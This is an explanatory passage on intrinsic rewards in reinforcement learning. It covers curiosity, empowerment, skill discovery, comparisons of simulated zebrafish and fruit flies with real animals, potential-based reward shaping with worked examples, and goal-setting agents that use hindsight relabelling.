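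An agent that seeks empowerment may find the spot with the most options and stay there. According to Hadi, Keller said that for this reason empowerment suits an agent learning how to move and what it can control, while curiosity is better at keeping it exploring.

Skill discovery applies a similar idea to whole patterns of behaviour. The best-known version is DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. At the start of an episode the program draws a number z, say from 1 to 8, and the policy takes it as an extra input. Each value of z becomes a separate skill. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and tries to guess z. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, write the reward at each step as:

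r = log q(z|s) − log π(a|s, z)

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the right skill. If there are eight skills and the discriminator can only guess at random, that probability is 1/8 and the term is −3 bits. The term rises to zero as the probability approaches 1, so the agent earns more reward when its skills lead to recognizably different states. The second term rewards the agent for actions its policy was unlikely to choose, which keeps it from repeating a single routine within each skill.

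The formula doesn't require the differences between skills to be interesting. Once the discriminator can tell eight skills apart, the first term can't rise any further, so eight skills that stop a metre apart score as well on it as eight that cross the building.

### Playing without a score

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It got more than 30% of the way through and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It stopped at a pit 38% of the way in, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The agent had never seen what lay beyond the pit, so it had no signal that the jump was worth attempting.

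What the agent had learned transferred partly to other levels. The same policy covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3, compared with 12 for an agent trained there from scratch for the usual time. It did poorly on Level 2, which is set at night and looks quite different, until it had trained there for a while. But further training on Level 3, again with only curiosity as reward, cut the distance from 319 to 98. The agent had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and had already learned to predict everything leading up to it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. An agent trained on curiosity alone can therefore lose skills it already has, because nothing rewards it for keeping them.

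Burda and colleagues extended this work to 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with the program controlling both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. They removed both the score and the signal that tells an agent the game is over. In some games an agent can score well just by staying alive, so learning from the game-over signal could have taught it to score well. They used the scores only to measure the agents' performance afterwards.

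Curious agents using the action-related features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those using features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. With more computing power, the Mario agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Pong, the two curious agents kept up longer and longer rallies until they hit a limit in the emulator, which began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding.

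Although the agents weren't trying to win these games, their scores rose because of how the games work. When a player dies, the game returns to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so it gets very little reward for a while. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each brick that disappears scores a point and makes the remaining pattern less familiar. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers do this on purpose, following each success with something new to keep human players interested.

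If that explanation is right, the results depend as much on how video games are designed as on curiosity. The curious agents did worse than random in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, which the researchers attributed either to scores that had little to do with exploring or to agents that explored badly. Outside games, there is often no designer to put novelty where it is useful. In his talk, Keller showed a simulated swimmer trained with the same kind of curiosity in a tank with a ball. Instead of playing with the ball, it stayed in place and twitched its joints, which was surprising enough to keep producing reward.

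### A virtual fish and a virtual fly

Animals behave in structured ways even when nobody rewards them, which makes them a useful test for these formulas. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, compared several intrinsic rewards with the behaviour of zebrafish larvae in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, researchers held a larva's head still and moved stripes past it so that it seemed to the larva that it was drifting backwards. The larva tried to swim, but the stripes kept moving regardless. After a while it gave up, then later tried again, and it kept alternating between the two.

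Keller and colleagues put a simulated swimmer in the same situation. Agents rewarded for prediction error, random network distillation, disagreement or learning progress each settled into a single behavior, either swimming constantly or not moving. Keller's team attribute this to rewards that fade as any one strategy becomes familiar, which leaves the agent no lasting reason to switch back and forth.

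Their own method, 3M-Progress, gives the agent two world models. The first learns how swimming works in open water and then never changes. The second learns how things work in the new situation. The mismatch ε is the distance between their predictions, ε̄ is a running average of recent mismatches, and the reward is the gap between them:

r = |ε̄ − ε|

Swimming produces a large mismatch when the head is fixed, because in open water it would have moved the fish forward. Resting produces hardly any, since a resting fish drifts backwards either way. If swimming gives ε = 1 and resting gives ε = 0, the average is near 0 after a long rest, so a burst of swimming gives a reward close to 1. As the agent keeps swimming, the average climbs towards 1 and the reward shrinks, until resting gives a larger reward. The first model never changes, so the difference between the two activities persists. The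 agent alternated between swimming and resting, as the larvae do.

Its internal activity also resembled that of the larvae. The researchers paired each recorded brain cell with the unit in the agent's network that followed it most closely, and they report that the agent accounted for nearly all of the variation that any model could explain. Hadi cautions that a good match is easier to get than it sounds, because two underlying patterns cover almost all of the brain activity during the task. Hadi also points out that the ordinary curiosity agent accounted for about 60% of the variation in brain activity while getting the behaviour wrong.

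The agent's reward was also not entirely intrinsic. While the first model was learning, the researchers rewarded the agent for swimming back into position and then resting, so that the model's training data would include both activities. They penalized effort in all later training. Agents trained on the other rewards didn't show the alternation, so it came from the 3M-Progress formula, but the researchers had made resting attractive.

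Kutscher and colleagues ran a larger comparison in October 2026 using a detailed simulation of a fruit fly. They trained agents on 20 intrinsic rewards, with no other reward, for 50 million decisions each. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven movements: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping or grooming. The researchers then froze each policy and placed the agent on a virtual ball in the dark, to match recordings of nine real flies.

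Nine of the 20 rewards produced an agent that never turned or only ever turned one way. DIAYN matched real flies best. Flies differ in how strongly they favour left or right, and nine of the DIAYN agent's skills differed in much the same way. Activity in one region of the fly's brain partly predicts which way it will turn about 8 to 15 seconds later. A simple statistical model using that activity predicted the direction correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% using the fly's recent movements. For the DIAYN agent, the model was correct 82.1% of the time using internal activity and 74.7% using movements. In both cases, predictions from internal activity were about 1.1 times as accurate as those from movements.

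The researchers gave the agent seven movements based on recordings of real flies, so it didn't learn to walk and needed the intrinsic reward only to learn when to use each movement. They also kept the agent to a single skill for each half-hour run, which makes it easier for runs to differ. This schedule can't fully explain the variety, though, because another skill-discovery method with the same schedule produced much less.

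The fish and the fly point towards different formulas, one based on prediction and the other on distinguishable skills. The two animals may have different drives, or each formula may suit the behaviour that the researchers chose to measure.

### Is curiosity the goal or the means?

Engineers mostly use intrinsic reward as a means to a task's reward. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, argue that in animals it is the other way round. On their account an animal has one permanent objective, which is to keep taking as wide a variety of paths through the world as possible. Food and water are worth having because an animal without them soon can't take any paths at all. They express the value of a state as:

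V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (H(action) + α H(outcome)) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, which is 2 bits if it picks evenly among four actions and zero if it always does the same thing. The second is the entropy of the action's outcome, weighted by α. The sum runs over all future steps, discounted by γ.

The formula can produce purposeful behaviour without any reward for it. For example, suppose a robot has five steps of battery left and is five steps from a charger that would keep it running for good. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0, wandering at random among four actions until the battery dies earns 2 bits a step for five steps, a discounted total of 8.2. Going straight to the charger earns nothing for five steps and 2 bits a step from then on, a discounted total of 11.8, so the robot goes to the charger.

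Other values of α roughly reproduce other drives. A negative α favours actions with predictable results, which is close to empowerment. A large positive α favours surprises, which is close to information gain if the "states" are the agent's own beliefs. In one demonstration, a simulated four-legged robot trained on path entropy walked, turned and jumped, while the same robot rewarded for speed to the right only ran to the right.

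Like Singh and colleagues, Moreno-Bote and colleagues point to rats that would rather explore than stay with their food. They add that monkeys give up some of their reward for information that brings them no reward.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, take the more traditional view that exploring is worthwhile for the sake of later reward. They start from an ideal learner that knows what kinds of world it might be in and plans for the fact that it will learn more. For such a learner, the value of any situation has two parts:

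value = value of information + value of opportunity

The value of opportunity is what the learner could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing so far. The value of information is how much its knowledge adds to that. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on an edible weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best plant around, but one time in ten there is a better bush nearby, and going to look uses energy and means missing a meal. Whether the caterpillar should look depends on how much weight it gives to future meals. If it discounts them steeply, it should stay and eat.

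On this view, most curiosity bonuses are rough estimates of the value of information, and they fail where the estimate is poor. A noisy television produces a lot of prediction error, but watching it won't help the agent get more reward later. Exploring an empty section of a maze can be worthwhile because it leaves a smaller area to search. Lidayan and colleagues also show how to repair such bonuses using potentials, a technique from reward shaping.

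Moreno-Bote and colleagues report that monkeys work for information even when it can't change the outcome. Such information has no value to an ideal learner, which seems to be a problem for the traditional view, but that view doesn't require each monkey to calculate the value of information. Evolution may have given monkeys a general taste for information because it is usually useful, much like people's taste for sweetness. The path-entropy account has to explain the taste for sweetness in the same way, as a drive that once helped people stay alive and now misfires. Both accounts can therefore explain most animal behavior as evolved rules of thumb, so examples of animals exploring for no reward won't show which one is right.

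The traditional view better explains when curiosity is a mistake. In the dark-room experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the best reward penalized surprise. That makes sense if curiosity is a means to catching worms, because it won't always help catch them. If variety is the ultimate goal, it is hard to say why watching a noisy television forever would be wrong. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since their theory implies that a gambler who found a roulette wheel with enough possible bets would never leave it.

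Their definitions also have a problem. They call a reward intrinsic only if it depends on the agent's policy, because then the agent can change it by changing how it behaves. The entropy of the agent's own choices is intrinsic by this rule. The entropy of outcomes depends only on the state and the action, so it would be extrinsic if used alone, even though it is the part of the formula that most resembles curiosity.

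In software, the programmer decides whether an agent's primary objective is path entropy or a task's reward, and the agent will learn either way.

### Which skill is wanted?

Agents trained this way do learn something useful. Pathak and colleagues let an agent explore one Doom maze with only curiosity as its reward, then moved it to a different maze and began rewarding it for finding the vest. It learned faster and scored higher than an agent that had both rewards from the start but had not explored beforehand. The agent also learns a world model. Keller's fish used the model only to compute the reward, but other systems use such models to rehearse actions before taking them.

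The training can't determine which of the agent's abilities people want. One of Burda's simulated robots, a four-legged "ant", learned something like walking from curiosity alone. The researchers had trouble scoring it because the task's usual measure is distance along a racetrack, and the ant's training hadn't rewarded it for following the track. If they had wanted it to follow the track, they would have had to specify that goal.

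Telling an agent which behaviour is wanted may take little feedback. If an agent has learned eight distinct skills, a person can watch each one once and pick one. That choice provides 3 bits of feedback for behaviour that took millions of steps to learn. This works only if the wanted skill is among the eight, which the intrinsic reward doesn't guarantee. For example, the skills might all be ways of crossing a room when the person wants the robot to carry a cup without spilling it.

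Choosing the formula also takes feedback, as the searches for the best reward did. The DIAYN agent never compared its turns with those of real flies, but Kutscher and colleagues had to compare the finished agents with real flies to tell that DIAYN was the best of the 20 rewards.

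## How does intrinsic reward differ from reward shaping?

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, defines reward shaping as training an agent on the task's reward R plus an extra term F, while its designer still judges it by R alone. Pathak and colleagues' Doom maze experiment fits this definition because they added a curiosity reward to the task's reward, but their Super Mario Bros. experiment does not, because curiosity was the agent's only reward.

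A curiosity bonus can therefore be both intrinsic reward and reward shaping, because "intrinsic" describes what the reward is calculated from and "shaping" describes how engineers use it. Plenty of shaping isn't intrinsic, such as giving a football robot points for moving closer to the ball. Lidayan and colleagues, who call both kinds of reward pseudo-rewards, observe that researchers tend to say "intrinsic motivation" for terms that would suit almost any environment and "reward shaping" for terms that suit one task.

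The two also differ formally. In the classical theory of shaping, F depends only on the step the agent has just taken (where it was, what it did and where it ended up). A curiosity bonus depends on everything the agent has seen before, so the same step earns less as it becomes familiar. This matters because the main theorem about when an extra shaping reward is safe to add covered only the classical kind.

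### How a helpful bonus goes wrong

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress toward it. Bahrpeyma recounts that the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

The same thing can happen on a line of three squares, numbered 0, 1 and 2, followed by a goal square. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the run. The agent starts on square 1, and γ is 0.9. Walking to the goal takes two steps and has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while moving back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever has a return of 0.

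Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal. The walk earns 1 for the first step and 1 + 2 = 3 for the last, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Shuttling earns 1 on every other step, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. The designer meant the bonus to help the agent find the goal, but it makes staying away from the goal the best policy.

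Subtracting 1 for each step back removes almost all of the gain from shuttling. Each deduction comes one step after the bonus it offsets, so it counts for 10% less, which leaves shuttling worth 0.53.

### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which might be a guess at how promising the state is. The agent's bonus for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

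F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Let squares 0, 1 and 2 have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and let the goal have a potential of 0. The step from 1 to 2 now gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and the step back gives 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. The last step, into the goal, has a bonus of 0 − 2 = −2, which cancels the task's reward of 2. The walk to the goal is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8. Each round trip between 1 and 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, and repeating it forever is worth −0.19 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = −1.

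| | Task reward only | With 1 per step nearer | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Shuttle forever | 0 | 5.26 | −1 |

Both numbers in the last column are exactly 1 less than the true values in the first, and 1 is the potential of the starting square. To see why, add up the bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

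The first bracket contains +γφ(s₁) and the next contributes −γφ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to φ(s₂), φ(s₃) and every later potential, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. After N steps only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. If the run ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, the agent's shaped return is its true return minus φ(s₀), whatever path it takes. Subtracting the same number from every policy's return doesn't change which policy is best. This holds for any starting state, so the best action in each state also stays the same.

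The condition about endings is easy to overlook. Suppose a pit to the left of square 0 also ends the run and gives no reward, but the designer has assigned it a potential of 3 by mistake. Walking into it gives −1 for the first step and 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 for the second, for a discounted return of −1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 1.43, which is more than the 0.8 for walking to the goal. In 2017 Marek Grześ proposed the general remedy, which is to treat the potential as zero at the last step of a run, wherever the agent is.

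Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F depends only on the current step and doesn't have the potential form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. The proof works by constructing such an environment. For example, if a bonus gives one action 0.4 more than a potential could account for, one can build an environment in which that action is 0.2 worse than the alternative, and the bonus will make it look 0.2 better.

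This result shows only that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment, and Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a ban on all other kinds. If the goal in the example gave a reward of 10, a bonus of 1 per step would do no harm, because the walk would be worth 10.9 and shuttling still only 5.26. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

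### Shaping as a head start

The theorem leaves open what a potential does for the agent. Some algebra answers this. Put the bonus into the formula for the reward prediction error and regroup the terms:

δ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)
= r + γ[V(s′) + φ(s′)] − [V(s) + φ(s)]

The second line is the error of an agent without the bonus whose value estimates are all higher by φ. So an agent with shaping whose estimates start at zero makes the same corrections as an agent without shaping whose estimates start at φ. Wiewiora proved a version of this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for agents that keep an estimate for each action. Bahrpeyma adds that the two agents behave identically only if they choose actions by comparing estimates, and that the equivalence may fail for neural networks.

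Potential-based shaping therefore works like advice about where value probably lies. The best potentials would be the true values, which are 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for squares 0, 1 and 2. With these, every step towards the goal earns exactly zero once the task's reward is included, and every step away earns a negative reward. An agent that looked only one step ahead would go straight to the goal. But a designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train the agent. In practice the potential is a guess, and a bad guess can slow learning because the agent has to unlearn it.

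Even a sensible guess may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on a humanoid robot, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. But its results depended much less on the size of the bonus than those of ordinary shaping.

### When the task pays nothing

If reaching the goal no longer gives a reward and the potentials stay the same, walking to the goal has a return of 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. Shuttling still has a return of −1. Standing still on square 1 gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 per step, and over an endless run the discounted total is also −1.

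This follows from the telescoping sum. If every policy's true return is zero, then every policy's shaped return is −φ(s₀), and the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another. It might still head for square 2 at first, since the potentials act like initial value estimates. But nothing would sustain those estimates, and they would fade, just as the corridor's value did in the first section after someone emptied the dish.

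So potential-based shaping can help an agent reach a goal sooner, but it can't supply the goal. An intrinsic reward that trains an agent on its own has to supply one by changing which policy is optimal, which would be a fault in a shaping bonus. In a game with no score, running right is no better than standing still, and the Mario agent learned to run because the curiosity reward made running better.

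### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Most curiosity bonuses can't be written as a change in φ(s), since they depend on more than the current state. Lidayan and colleagues extended the theory to cover them by letting the potential depend on h, the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards:

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Here h′ is the history with the latest step added. For example, φ(h) could be the number of different places the agent has visited. With γ = 0.99 and ten places visited, going somewhere new gives a reward of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, and going back to an old place gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1.

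In their account, a situation's value consists of opportunity and information, and a potential over histories can reflect both. Their caterpillar example shows why an ordinary agent needs help with information. The caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. Going to a nearby bush uses 5 units, and there is a one in ten chance that the bush provides 150 per step; otherwise it provides nothing. With γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420, while checking the bush, and coming back if it is bare, is worth 600.

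Many common algorithms would never check, because they choose the best fixed policy given the agent's current beliefs and ignore what it will learn on the way. Under such an algorithm, the alternative to the weed is to go to the bush and stay there whatever the agent finds, which is worth only 280. A bonus for gathering information can make up for this omission.

Lidayan and colleagues classify pseudo-rewards by the kind of value they signal. Rewards for getting closer to a goal signal opportunity, while those based on prediction error, visit counts or skill discovery signal information. This mostly matches the common division between shaping and intrinsic motivation, but there are exceptions. A penalty for surprise is usually considered intrinsic, yet it signals opportunity because it steers the agent away from places where things are likely to go wrong. Such a penalty would help a driverless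 car near an erratic driver, but it might also make the car avoid Times Square because it can't predict the advertisements there.

Empowerment is equivalent to the entropy of the agent's actions minus the entropy of those actions once the result is known. The first term encourages the agent to try many actions, while subtracting the second discourages it from going where its actions stop having predictable effects. This explains why agents seeking empowerment in earlier work shut themselves in a tiny corner to escape predators or lava. They had few options in the corner, but they would have had none if caught.

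### When a potential over histories is safe

Whether these potentials are safe depends on what the designer is optimizing. In meta-reinforcement learning, an outer program trains a learner to learn well and scores it by the total reward it collects over its lifetime, including while it makes early mistakes. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a pseudo-reward is guaranteed to leave the best learner unchanged if and only if it has the potential form over histories. The proof again uses the telescoping sum, and it assumes that the pseudo-reward goes only to the outer program and the learner receives only the task's real rewards.

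The researchers tested this with a gambling problem. A learner gets ten pulls on two levers, one that pays out 10% of the time and one that pays out 90%, but it doesn't know which is which. Without shaping, the outer program starts with learners that switch levers too much and only gradually corrects them. To encourage learners to stick with a lever that had paid, the researchers counted the pulls of whichever lever paid out first.

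Using this count as a potential helped the outer program find good learners sooner, and it still ended up with the best strategy. Using the count directly as reward made the program settle on learners that stuck to the first lever that won, whatever happened next. If a learner picks its first lever at random and wins, there is a one in ten chance that it has picked the bad lever. If it then keeps pulling the bad lever, it earns very little money despite collecting a lot of pseudo-reward.

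In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer cares less about the agent's early mistakes than about the policy it ends up with. That policy plays one episode at a time, but the history runs through the whole of training, so the potential doesn't go back to zero between episodes. If an episode starts with history h and ends N steps later with history h″, the shaped return is:

true return − φ(h) + γᴺφ(h″)

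The last term depends on what the agent does during the episode, so it could favour the wrong policy. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this problem eventually goes away if the potential can never fall and has an upper limit, because such a potential eventually has no room left for large increases. From then on, the bonus can make up for at most a tiny loss of real reward, so a policy that is best with the bonus is within that tiny amount of the best without it. The proof requires episodes of equal length, so if one ends early, the program has to add the pseudo-rewards for the missing steps at the end.

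For example, the researchers gave an agent 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and used the number of levers tried so far as the potential. That number can't fall and can't exceed 100. The agent tried more levers than it would have otherwise, then settled on the rewarding one. When the agent instead got a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it could collect the bonus without limit, and it kept leaving the rewarding lever to do so.

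The theorem doesn't limit how long the count of new things can keep rising. In a large environment, it might rise for longer than anyone is willing to train the agent, and the bonus can still distort the agent's behaviour until the count levels off.

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, was a more demanding trial. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of one slope, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to build momentum. It loses a point for every step until it arrives, up to 200 steps. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the car for getting away from the bottom of the valley:

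- A bonus for its current distance from the bottom made the car go further early in training. It then learned to avoid the flag, because arriving would end the supply of bonuses.
- With that distance as a potential over states, the car didn't learn to avoid the flag, but it also learned no faster than without help. One likely reason is that each time it rolled back down, it lost what it had gained on the way up.
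- With the greatest distance so far as a potential over histories, rolling back cost it very little. The car explored further and learned to reach the flag sooner.

The researchers chose the last potential after working out why the others had failed. The Mountain Car results are therefore good evidence that a well-chosen potential can be both safe and useful, but putting a bonus into the right form isn't enough to make it useful.

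### Curiosity that doesn't get stuck

Prediction error rises and falls as the agent moves, so it breaks the rule that the potential must never fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two potentials and adding them.

A shaping reward can encourage an agent to visit unfamiliar places. The program freezes a model and uses the model's error on each state as that state's potential. The error can be large in front of a noisy television, but because the model is frozen, the potential depends only on where the agent is. The agent earns reward for arriving and loses it on leaving, and it can't raise its total by staying.

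The other is for learning how the world works. The program keeps a fixed set of remembered transitions and tests the agent's world model on them as it trains. The potential is the model's best accuracy so far. Watching random pictures can't raise this accuracy indefinitely, even if some of the remembered transitions come from the television. To keep the agent exploring, the program can occasionally refresh the frozen model and the test set, but only between episodes, and it must leave the test set alone long enough for the accuracy to level off.

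One experiment tested this in a row of eight states with a reward only at the far end. Near the start were two states where the agent could "watch TV", which moved it at random between the two. When the curiosity bonus was large enough, an ordinary curious agent reliably ended up watching TV and earned almost no task reward. The agent with the converted bonus reached the reward and learned to do so faster than an agent with no bonus.

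The theory predicts the escape from the television. The gain in speed is weaker evidence, because the researchers set the frozen model's errors by hand. The error was 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so the potential pointed roughly towards the reward. A real frozen model would often make large errors in unfamiliar places away from the reward too.

The conversion also has a drawback. If the task gives no reward, every policy is about equally good once the accuracy stops improving, as with any other potential. An agent trained on converted curiosity alone might keep a good world model, but it would have no lasting reason to use the skills it had learned. The agents in the previous section that learned to play games without a score needed the unsafe, unconverted kind of curiosity.

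### Paying the bonus back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct method. The agent receives its intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two. Their discounted total is 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. Reward on the last step is multiplied by 0.81, so the program deducts 1.45 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.79 there to bring the discounted total to zero.

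This works for almost any bonus, and nobody has to devise a potential for it. The only condition is that the bonus must not depend on what the agent does afterwards, which rules out empowerment. Although the bonuses are deducted at the end, they still encourage the agent to explore in the meantime, because it takes a long time to connect the deduction with something it did near the beginning.

Because of the large deduction, the agent learns that the places where it finishes episodes are bad, even though these are often the places an exploring agent should visit. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that bonuses and deductions are both close to zero on average.

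They tested the method in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent got a bonus of α for its first visit to a place in each episode, α/2 for its second, and so on. Each entry below gives the millions of training steps before the agent could reliably reach the goal, followed by the average length of an episode after that:

| Size of bonus (α) | Bonus paid back, average subtracted | Ordinary bonus | No bonus |
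|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.67 million; 36.4 steps | 1.46 million; 37.3 steps | 2.95 million; 35.9 steps |
| 0.02 | 1.67 million; 51.8 steps | 2.88 million; 60.5 steps | Never |
| 0.025 | 1.26 million; 51.2 steps | 6.07 million; 62.0 steps | Never |

The agents in the first row also discounted later rewards more steeply, which the researchers think made the task easier to learn. The larger the ordinary bonus, the more it hindered the agent, and the more the agent gained from having it subtracted later. With the smallest bonus, the ordinary version learned fastest, and the agent with no bonus ended up with the shortest route.

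The version that paid back the bonus without subtracting the average never learned the task in the last two settings, even though it has the same mathematical guarantee as the version that succeeded. The guarantee concerns which policy is best, and an agent can still fail to find that policy.

Lidayan and colleagues argue that if the bonus represents the value of information, it makes no sense to cancel it at the end of every episode, because what the agent learned in one episode will still be useful in the next. They seem right about what the bonus is supposed to measure. An agent that spends an episode mapping a maze has gained something, but cancelling the bonus makes its total bonus for that episode zero.

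However, cancelling the bonus protects the task from the first episode onwards, even if the bonus never stabilises, whereas a potential that carries over between episodes does so only eventually. The key-and-door experiment can't show whether this advantage outweighs the objection, because it reset its visit counts to zero at the start of each episode, so its bonus never measured lasting knowledge.

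Bahrpeyma's review describes how Forbes's group has since developed the idea. One later method gradually subtracts each bonus over the rest of the episode. Another, from 2025, uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus at each step. If an action looks worse than average for the task, the program lowers its bonus until the action also looks worse overall. On Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game, this method kept the benefit of curiosity. The earlier corrections removed that benefit along with the bonus's dangers, and did no better than exploring without a bonus.

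### What the proofs leave out

Bahrpeyma concludes that most of this theory is about safety, meaning which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Far fewer results address which bonuses speed up learning, and those cover only particular cases.

The proofs also describe idealized learners, and modern systems can behave differently. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential doesn't affect what an agent learns, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko that found it measurably affects agents with neural networks.

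Another difficulty arises when the potential changes during training, as it must if it comes from the agent's own improving estimates. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe as long as each bonus uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived, because the terms then still cancel. But many systems store past steps and train on them again much later, and recalculating the bonus can easily mix old and new potentials.

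In the line of squares, suppose the agent's stored steps use the original potentials of 1 and 2 for squares 1 and 2, and the program has since doubled them to 2 and 4. If it updates the potential of the square the agent arrived at but not the one it left, the step from 1 to 2 earns 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and the step back earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Shuttling between the two squares is now worth 12.7 and walking to the goal 2.6, so shuttling earns the agent even more than it did with the original faulty bonus. Recalculating both potentials restores the cancellation, but the agent then has to learn from rewards that change whenever the potentials do.

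## Can an agent invent its own goals and reward itself for reaching them?

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") chooses an outcome, tries to bring it about, and rewards itself if it succeeds. An agent that learns from curiosity alone doesn't aim at any particular outcome, and it can lose a skill once the results stop surprising it. An autotelic agent's reward needn't fade, because it can be as large the hundredth time the agent reaches a goal as the first. A person can also ask the trained agent for an outcome it has practised.

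### Learning from missed goals

The policy of an autotelic agent takes a goal g as an extra input alongside the state s, so one network can learn to push a puck left or right depending on the goal. The reward function, r(s, g), also depends on both. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent generates a goal, such as "puck at 50 cm".
2. It acts, using its policy for that goal.
3. Its reward function compares the result with the goal.
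4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, as it would with any other reward.
5. The program scores the same attempt again as if the agent had been aiming at something else.

The fifth step is hindsight relabelling, which treats the outcome an agent reached as if it had been the goal. Leslie Kaelbling used a form of it in 1993, and Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. It helps because a beginner rarely reaches the goal it picked. If a ball lands half a metre short of a bucket, the agent can still learn from the throw as a successful attempt to hit the spot where it landed.

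Suppose the reward is 1 when the puck is at the goal and 0 otherwise. A robot aiming for 50 cm makes four pushes, which leave the puck at 10, 18, 25 and 30 cm, and all four earn 0. The program has stored each push as a starting state, an action, a resulting state, a goal and a reward. The first three would be the same whatever the robot was aiming at, so the program can swap the goal and recalculate the reward. For the last push:

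(s, a, s′, 50 cm, 0) → (s, a, s′, 30 cm, 1)

The first push can also count as a step towards any of the four places the puck went on to reach, the second towards any of the remaining three, and so on. One failed run therefore provides ten examples of how to get somewhere. The new rewards are accurate, since the puck did reach those places, but the robot learns from them only about places the puck has already been.

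### Pictures as goals

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm using only camera images. Each goal was an image of how the table should look, for example with a puck in a certain place. Comparing the current image with the goal pixel by pixel works badly because, when the puck doesn't overlap its target position, moving it slightly closer leaves the number of wrong pixels unchanged. The score therefore doesn't show whether the arm is making progress.

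The researchers used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training also makes the codes follow a simple bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw from that distribution usually corresponds to a plausible picture. The arm first moved at random to collect pictures for training the autoencoder. It then set itself goals by drawing random codes. If z is the code of what the camera sees and z_g is the code of the goal, the reward is:

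r = −‖z − z_g‖

If each code had only two numbers, a view coded as (0.2, 0.5) and a goal coded as (0.5, 0.9) would be 0.5 apart, so the reward would be −0.5. An exact match gives 0, the highest possible reward.

This formula can score any view against any goal, so the program could relabel an attempt with goals the arm had never reached. Half of the substitute goals came from later in the same run, and half were new random codes. In simulated pushing, this mixture worked much better than either kind alone.

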